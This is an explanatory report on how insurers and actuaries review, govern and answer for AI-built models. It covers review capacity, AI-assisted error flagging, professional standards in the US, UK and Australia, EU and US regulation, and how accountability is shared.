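An insurer doesn't have to use every model that AI can build. If a team can properly review 10 models a month and AI produces 40, the insurer can choose the 10 most valuable, reuse tested components, or exempt from review the models whose mistakes would cost little. He et al. recommend that companies plan review capacity this way, by setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance what can go without human review, and tracking what people no longer look at.

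Building a model quickly can also mislead managers about how much time AI saves. Leib cites a 2025 study by the research group METR, in which experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved since then, and at the company in the study by He and colleagues, developers roughly doubled their output after about nine months of use. Leib's advice that insurers should time the whole task, including review and rework, still holds, because an actuarial model is complete only when someone has validated it and can defend the result.

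### Using AI to help with review

AI can also reduce the number of reviews by choosing which reserves people check. Take the earlier example of 1,000 reserves, 20 of which contain a material error. Suppose an AI flags 12 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 correct reserves, and a person reviews only those 61. If that person finds 60% of the errors among them, as before, the corrections save £36 million. The reviews cost £1.2 million and wrong overrides about £0.5 million. The insurer gains £34.3 million, compared with £30.2 million when people reviewed every reserve, and needs 94% fewer reviews.

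This excludes the cost of the AI and depends heavily on how many errors the AI flags. With the same number of false alarms, the AI must flag at least 53% of the errors for the insurer to do better than with full human review. If it flagged only 8 of the 20 errors, the gain would fall to about £22 million.

A person and an AI can both review everything when the stakes justify it. If each finds 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. If the AI finds only the errors that the person also finds, the rate stays at 60%.

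Older spreadsheet checkers caught some kinds of errors that people often missed, but they also shared some of people's weaknesses. Aurigemma and Panko describe an experiment by Anderson in which software found 82% of planted errors where a number was stored as text, while people found 15%. For incorrect ranges, people found 57% and the software found 9%. In Aurigemma and Panko's own experiment, which used natural errors, two checking programs usefully flagged only 5 of a possible 970. Like people, the programs were weakest on planning errors. Current LLMs may do far better because, unlike those programs, they can read a description of the task. An insurer can find out by giving an LLM and its reviewers the same planted errors and comparing which ones each misses.

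The insurer should give the LLM a written description of the problem and relevant internal documents, because payment data alone may not show what has changed. Reviewers should make their own assessment before reading the LLM's comments, or they may check only what it mentions. Someone should also keep sampling the reserves it doesn't flag, because its detection rate may change whenever the supplier updates the model.

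## Who answers for the result: professional standards, governance and law

An actuary who signs a reserve remains answerable for it even if a trained algorithm calculated the figure or an outside supplier built the algorithm. The Actuaries Institute's *Considerations for AI adoption* (2026), a paper for Australian actuaries, states that if an actuary relies on an AI system's mistake, accountability "sits wholly with the Member" of the profession.

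Boards, regulators and policyholders need someone to answer for a reserve because they can rarely check it themselves. They take the actuary's signature as evidence that a competent person has judged the figure fit to use. An algorithm cannot owe them a duty, face a disciplinary hearing or pay compensation. The insurer may be able to sue the algorithm's supplier, but the supplier may never have seen the insurer's claims data and did not decide to use the algorithm for this reserve.

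An actuary can be answerable for a wrong result without being at fault. In the earlier example, an actuary properly tested a £40 million reserve, but an unexpected court ruling then raised the cost to £48 million. That actuary may have to explain the work but has a good defence.

Several parties can also be answerable for the same mistake. Suppose a supplier's faulty score leads an insurer to undercharge its customers by £2.7 million, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at £200,000. The insurer bears the other £2.5 million. Its regulator may ask how it chose the supplier, and the actuary's professional body may ask how the actuary tested the score. The liability cap does not change the actuary's professional duties.

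Professional standards bind the members of the bodies that adopt them, and laws bind insurers and sometimes their managers. Guidance is not binding, but a disciplinary panel could use it to judge what a careful actuary would have done.

### The international governance framework

The International Actuarial Association published its November 2025 AI governance framework as educational material and states that nothing in it is a requirement, even where the wording suggests otherwise. The framework draws on ISAP 1, the association's model standard, which binds actuaries only where a national standard-setter has adopted it.

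Under the framework, the board has ultimate responsibility for the company's use of AI, and each model has an owner who is accountable for it from design to retirement. The owner approves the model's data, monitors its performance, and decides when to retrain it or stop using it. Actuaries remain accountable for how they use a supplier's model.

This division can leave a gap in oversight when the model's owner and the person who signs the result work in different departments. Suppose the claims department owns an AI system that approves simple claims, which speeds up settlement. The reserving actuary may then mistake the higher payments for a rise in risk, as in the earlier settlement example. The claims department has little reason to mark the claims that AI has influenced unless somebody asks. The Actuaries Institute suggests that actuaries request such a marker in the data so that they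 can distinguish a change in claims handling from a change in risk.

The framework also describes how insurers rate models as high, medium or low risk and give the riskiest the most scrutiny. Typical criteria are the possible financial loss, the model's complexity, and its effect on reserves, capital, prices or the fair treatment of customers. For AI, the association suggests adding three criteria: how easily people can explain the model, how much it does on its own, and how much it depends on outside suppliers.

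The Actuaries Institute favours rating each use of a model instead of the model as a whole. In one of its examples, a single motor insurance model provides rough quotes for a comparison website, sets premiums with human oversight, and automatically declines some applicants. A mistake in a rough quote may do little harm, but a wrongful decline leaves someone without cover. A single rating would be too strict for the quotes or too lax for the declines. Rating each use also means an insurer has to reassess an approved model before using it for a new purpose.

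Independent validation is testing by competent people who did not build the model. The association would make an exception only where the burden is out of proportion to the risk. Before they start, the validators should settle:

- which criteria the model has to meet
- how to treat undesirable behaviour and known bias in the training data
- how to measure the uncertainty in the output
- what training users need to interpret the results

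They then test the model on data it has not seen. If it keeps learning after launch, they should keep testing it.

Even independent validators can test the wrong thing, such as how accurately the care-management algorithm predicted costs, when its purpose was to find the patients who needed care. The association wants validation to establish whether a model fulfils the company's intended purpose.

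A supplier does not have to follow the framework, but the actuary should confirm that the supplier's controls are good enough for the intended use. The association encourages actuaries to validate the results themselves and insurers to check that their contracts allow audits. The Actuaries Institute adds that a supplier may update its model without telling anyone, so an insurer that validated a model in March could be using a different one in June. Re-running a fixed set of test cases every month would reveal some of these changes. A contract that requires advance notice would be better, because the insurer could then test the new version before using it.

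The framework's advice on human oversight is more general, namely that people should be involved at every stage, in proportion to the risk. For example, developers decide during design how much of a pricing process to automate, and once it is running, staff might have to approve outputs before anyone acts on them. The advice sets no minimum for how many mistakes those staff should catch, so an insurer could follow it without knowing whether they catch any.

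### Binding professional standards

In the United States, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 (ASOP 56) has covered modelling since October 2020. It applies to models in general, including AI models. An actuary who relies on a model that someone else developed should make a reasonable attempt to understand its original purpose, how it generally works, what it is most sensitive to, and its main strengths and limitations. The actuary must also disclose the extent of the reliance. Their code of conduct requires US actuaries to follow the standard, but they can depart from its guidance if they disclose and justify the departure.

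The UK's equivalent is the FRC's *Technical Actuarial Standard 100* (2023), or TAS 100. Its current version applies to technical actuarial work completed since 1 July 2023. According to MacLeod, a lawyer at the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the UK professional body, the standard applies to all IFoA members who do such work within its UK scope. Its fifth principle requires models to be fit for purpose, with enough controls and testing for users to rely on the results. Actuaries must understand the models they use, ensure appropriate governance, and identify any material bias.

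In October 2024, the FRC confirmed in its revised *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) that TAS 100 covers AI and machine learning models. The guidance is "persuasive not prescriptive". Under it, an actuary can understand a model by reading its code and parameters or, if the model is too complex for that, by using other tools to analyse how it produces its results. The actuary should consider the limitations of those tools. An actuary who still cannot understand the model may be unable to comply with TAS 100, which is binding.

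The roof score from an earlier section, produced by a supplier's model that the insurer could not inspect, shows how the American and British rules differ. Under ASOP 56, an actuary could use the score after a reasonable attempt to understand the model, provided they disclose the reliance. TAS 100 requires the actuary to understand the model's uses and limitations, so disclosure alone would not be enough. The FRC lets actuaries judge how much understanding they need, but expects more when a model is complex or strongly influences decisions. Comparing the scores with the insurer's own storm claims might therefore be sufficient, so the two standards may lead to similar checks in practice.

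The FRC also explains who is responsible when one model feeds another. In an earlier example, a reserving actuary relied on a pricing model's forecast that claims would be 70% of premiums, which was too low. Under TAS 100, the pricing actuary is responsible for the pricing model, and the reserving actuary must ensure that 70% is an appropriate assumption. If data scientists whose work falls outside the standard had built the pricing model, TAS 100 would require only the reserving actuary's check on the 70%, and nobody would have a duty under it to make sure the model itself was sound.

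An actuary who uses free, open-source code for technical actuarial work is responsible for its compliance too. The actuary can keep the effort proportionate to the risk, but can't assume that a program is correct just because many people use it.

In Australia, the binding texts are the Actuaries' Code and the professional standards. The Code requires competence and care, and Professional Standard 1 requires actuaries to keep their knowledge up to date. The 2026 paper is not mandatory, and the Code takes precedence if they conflict, but the paper shows how existing duties apply to new work. For instance, an actuary who uses AI to build a visual interface becomes responsible for programming errors in that interface, even if programming was never part of the job. The Institute also rejects describing AI agents as employees, because someone has to answer for what an agent does.

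| Country | Binding text | Duty when someone else built the model | Related guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ASOP 56 | Make a reasonable attempt to understand it, and disclose the reliance | American Academy of Actuaries' papers on AI |
| United Kingdom | TAS 100, Principle 5 | Understand it, and ensure it is fit for purpose and has sufficient controls | FRC's 2024 guidance on models |
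| Australia | Actuaries' Code | Use it with competence and care | Actuaries Institute's 2026 paper |

### What the law adds

Many people who build these algorithms or act on their output are not actuaries. The law can apply to them through the companies they work for.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not class motor and home insurance pricing or reserving as high-risk, so most of the examples in the earlier sections would fall outside the high-risk rules.

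Article 14 of the Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. An insurer that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For life and health pricing, it must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. An insurer that develops its own system has both sets of duties.

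Knowing about over-reliance may not be enough to prevent it. In the trial mentioned earlier, wrong advice still misled the doctors trained in AI literacy. The insurer's duty to give overseers authority and support may help more.

These high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing. Insurers should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date. The original wording covers a system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly, so an old pricing model could remain outside the rules for years.

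In an August 2025 opinion, EIOPA addressed much of what the high-risk rules leave out. It explained to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk, such as those for motor pricing. The opinion covers fairness, data, record-keeping, explainability, human oversight and security, all in proportion to the risk. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy. The opinion creates no new duties, but the laws it interprets, including Solvency II, are binding.

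In the United States, insurance rules come mainly from the states. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued it in some form. It reminds insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing laws, including those against unfair discrimination. It also says insurers should have a written programme for managing AI that covers suppliers. The bulletin lists the documents an examiner may ask to see, though it is not a statute.

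Some states have gone further. A Colorado regulation requires insurers to govern their use of outside consumer data, such as credit records, and of the algorithms that process it. It first applied to life insurers in 2023, and Colorado extended it to private motor and health insurers in October 2025. In California, a law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers from letting an algorithm alone deny treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision, though the law cannot ensure that they review the case carefully.

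British regulators are relying on existing rules. In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, published examples of good and poor practice in using AI. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA proposed no new rules but expects human oversight to be more than a formality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026) explains that the examples also cover tools from suppliers and tools embedded in other systems. For pension schemes, Mondaq's *AI In Pensions* (2026) reports the Pensions Regulator's position that trustees remain accountable for outcomes when they delegate work to advisers. A trustee who relies on an actuary's AI-assisted valuation therefore has a reason to ask how the actuary checked it.

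Australia has no law specific to AI either. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises insurers, banks and pension funds, wrote to the industry in April 2026. It said that its existing standards on governance, operational resilience, information security and suppliers apply to AI, and that it can take enforcement action where necessary.

### Do the duties work?

There is more evidence on whether companies have set up controls than on whether the controls prevent mistakes. For an early study, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in UK actuarial work*, Davies, Kinshuck and Paterson (2023) collected 104 survey responses and interviewed 37 people, mostly actuaries who already used these techniques. Most participants said their organisations had left formal governance unchanged because it worked well, though many had informally put more emphasis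 on explaining results.

Participants also said that few actuaries had the skills to review this work, especially in pensions and investment. An insurer can't arrange independent validation if the only person who understands a model is the one who built it. Participants even disagreed on whether a GLM counted as machine learning. At a company with separate procedures for AI, that classification could determine how much scrutiny the GLM received.

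In 2024, the IFoA followed this with a thematic review of how its members used data science. In a paper on its regulatory response, it referred to TAS 100 and to its own existing rules, the Actuaries' Code and APS X2. APS X2 requires members to consider whether another person should review their work, and whether that person should be independent of it. This duty is binding, but an actuary can meet it by considering a review and reasonably deciding against one.

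More recent Australian evidence suggests that financial services organisations are more confident in their management of AI risk than their controls warrant. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute's *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey that included 27 directors, executives and other decision-makers from financial services. Of these, 93% said their organisation used AI, and 74% rated its risk management as effective for AI. Yet fewer than half reported assessing the risks of using AI internally, and fewer than a third had AI-specific entries in their risk registers.

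These percentages are rough because they come from only 27 respondents, mainly from larger organisations. A company might also manage AI risks well under other headings. But regulators found similar weaknesses. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission reviewed 23 licensed firms in 2024 and found that some were not ready for the challenges of their AI use. In late 2025, APRA examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees. Most recognised that APRA's existing standards applied to AI, but few had put governance into practice.

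In Britain, the FCA similarly found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to challenge a decision when problems appeared. Adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 financial firms and found that 86% used AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people, at least formally, still made and carried out.

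The newest study, which concerns actuaries directly, comes from the Foresight Project, run by the Society of Actuaries' research institute and MIT's FutureTech research group. The society announced the project's first report on 1 December 2026 (Society of Actuaries, 2026). *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the research as exploratory and reports its finding that governance built for deterministic models is under strain from the outputs of generative AI. Exploratory research can identify a problem like this but is weak evidence of how common it is.

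The finding is plausible because an LLM can give different answers to the same input. A deterministic model always gives the same output, so a validator needs to run each test case only once. Suppose an LLM makes a serious mistake on 2% of runs of the same case. The chance that ten runs all come out right is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so a validator who repeats the test ten times will probably miss the problem. The validator would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

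Insurers do not need new governance for every trained algorithm. A gradient boosting machine or neural network used for pricing normally gives the same customer the same price until someone retrains it, so the older approach to governance still suits it. The UTS institute and the Actuaries Institute recommend adding rules for AI to a company's existing risk management instead of building a separate system.

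None of these studies measures whether the duties reduce errors. A researcher could use Colorado's staggered dates to find out, by comparing how often motor insurers corrected their pricing models before and after October 2025, in Colorado and in similar states without the regulation. If corrections rose only in Colorado, that would suggest the regulation made insurers look harder for errors, though it would not show how many they still missed.

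### Blame without control

A person who signs off on a result can be blamed for it even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

An actuary at an insurer can become answerable for model outputs that nobody has properly checked, simply because there are too many to review. Suppose the actuary has 160 hours a month to review 400 outputs, and a proper review takes three hours. The actuary can review 53 of them. If the company requires a signature on all 400, the actuary becomes answerable for the other 347 too, and the company can tell its regulator that a qualified person approved every output.

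The Actuaries Institute's case studies describe subtler problems. A claims assessor receives a recommendation to reject a claim, supported by quotations from the policy, and has little time to disagree. An underwriter can override an algorithm but rarely does. In reserving, managers may prefer whichever estimate is lower, the AI's or the traditional one. The actuary who signs the reserve may work for those managers and know less about the model than the data scientists who built it.

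Legal rules can have the same weakness. According to Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, concluded in July 2026 that existing governance rules are broadly adequate where a person remains in control of an AI tool. The law firm adds that the challenge grows as people become mere approvers.

The main reply is that professional duties also give the actuary power. An actuary who cannot understand a model can refuse to sign, limit the opinion to what they have checked, or disclose how far they relied on someone else's work. A manager who needs the signature then has a reason to provide more time or better information. If nobody had to sign, the actuary would lose that power, and the company would have less reason to pay for the review.

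This reply is convincing in the case of a senior actuary whose opinion the law requires, because the insurer cannot easily do without it. It is much weaker for a claims assessor who has to meet a daily target and could lose their job for refusing, or for a junior analyst who approves prices in a similar position. Holding these people responsible without giving them time or authority mostly protects the company.

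An insurer can reduce the problem by making people responsible for what they control. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute recommend that the person accountable for deploying an AI system should not be the only judge of its risks. In their example, a chief AI officer runs the systems and a chief risk officer independently oversees the risks. The institutes also found that responsibility for safe use often sits with technology departments, although other departments use the systems and know more about what could go wrong.

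After a serious mistake, the insurer or its regulator could ask whether the person who signed had access to the evidence, enough time to examine it, and the authority to block the result. If the signer had all three, it is fair to hold that person to account. In the example of the 400 outputs, the actuary lacked the time, so most of the responsibility belongs to the manager who demanded the signatures. The actuary is still answerable for signing without telling anyone that there was too little time.
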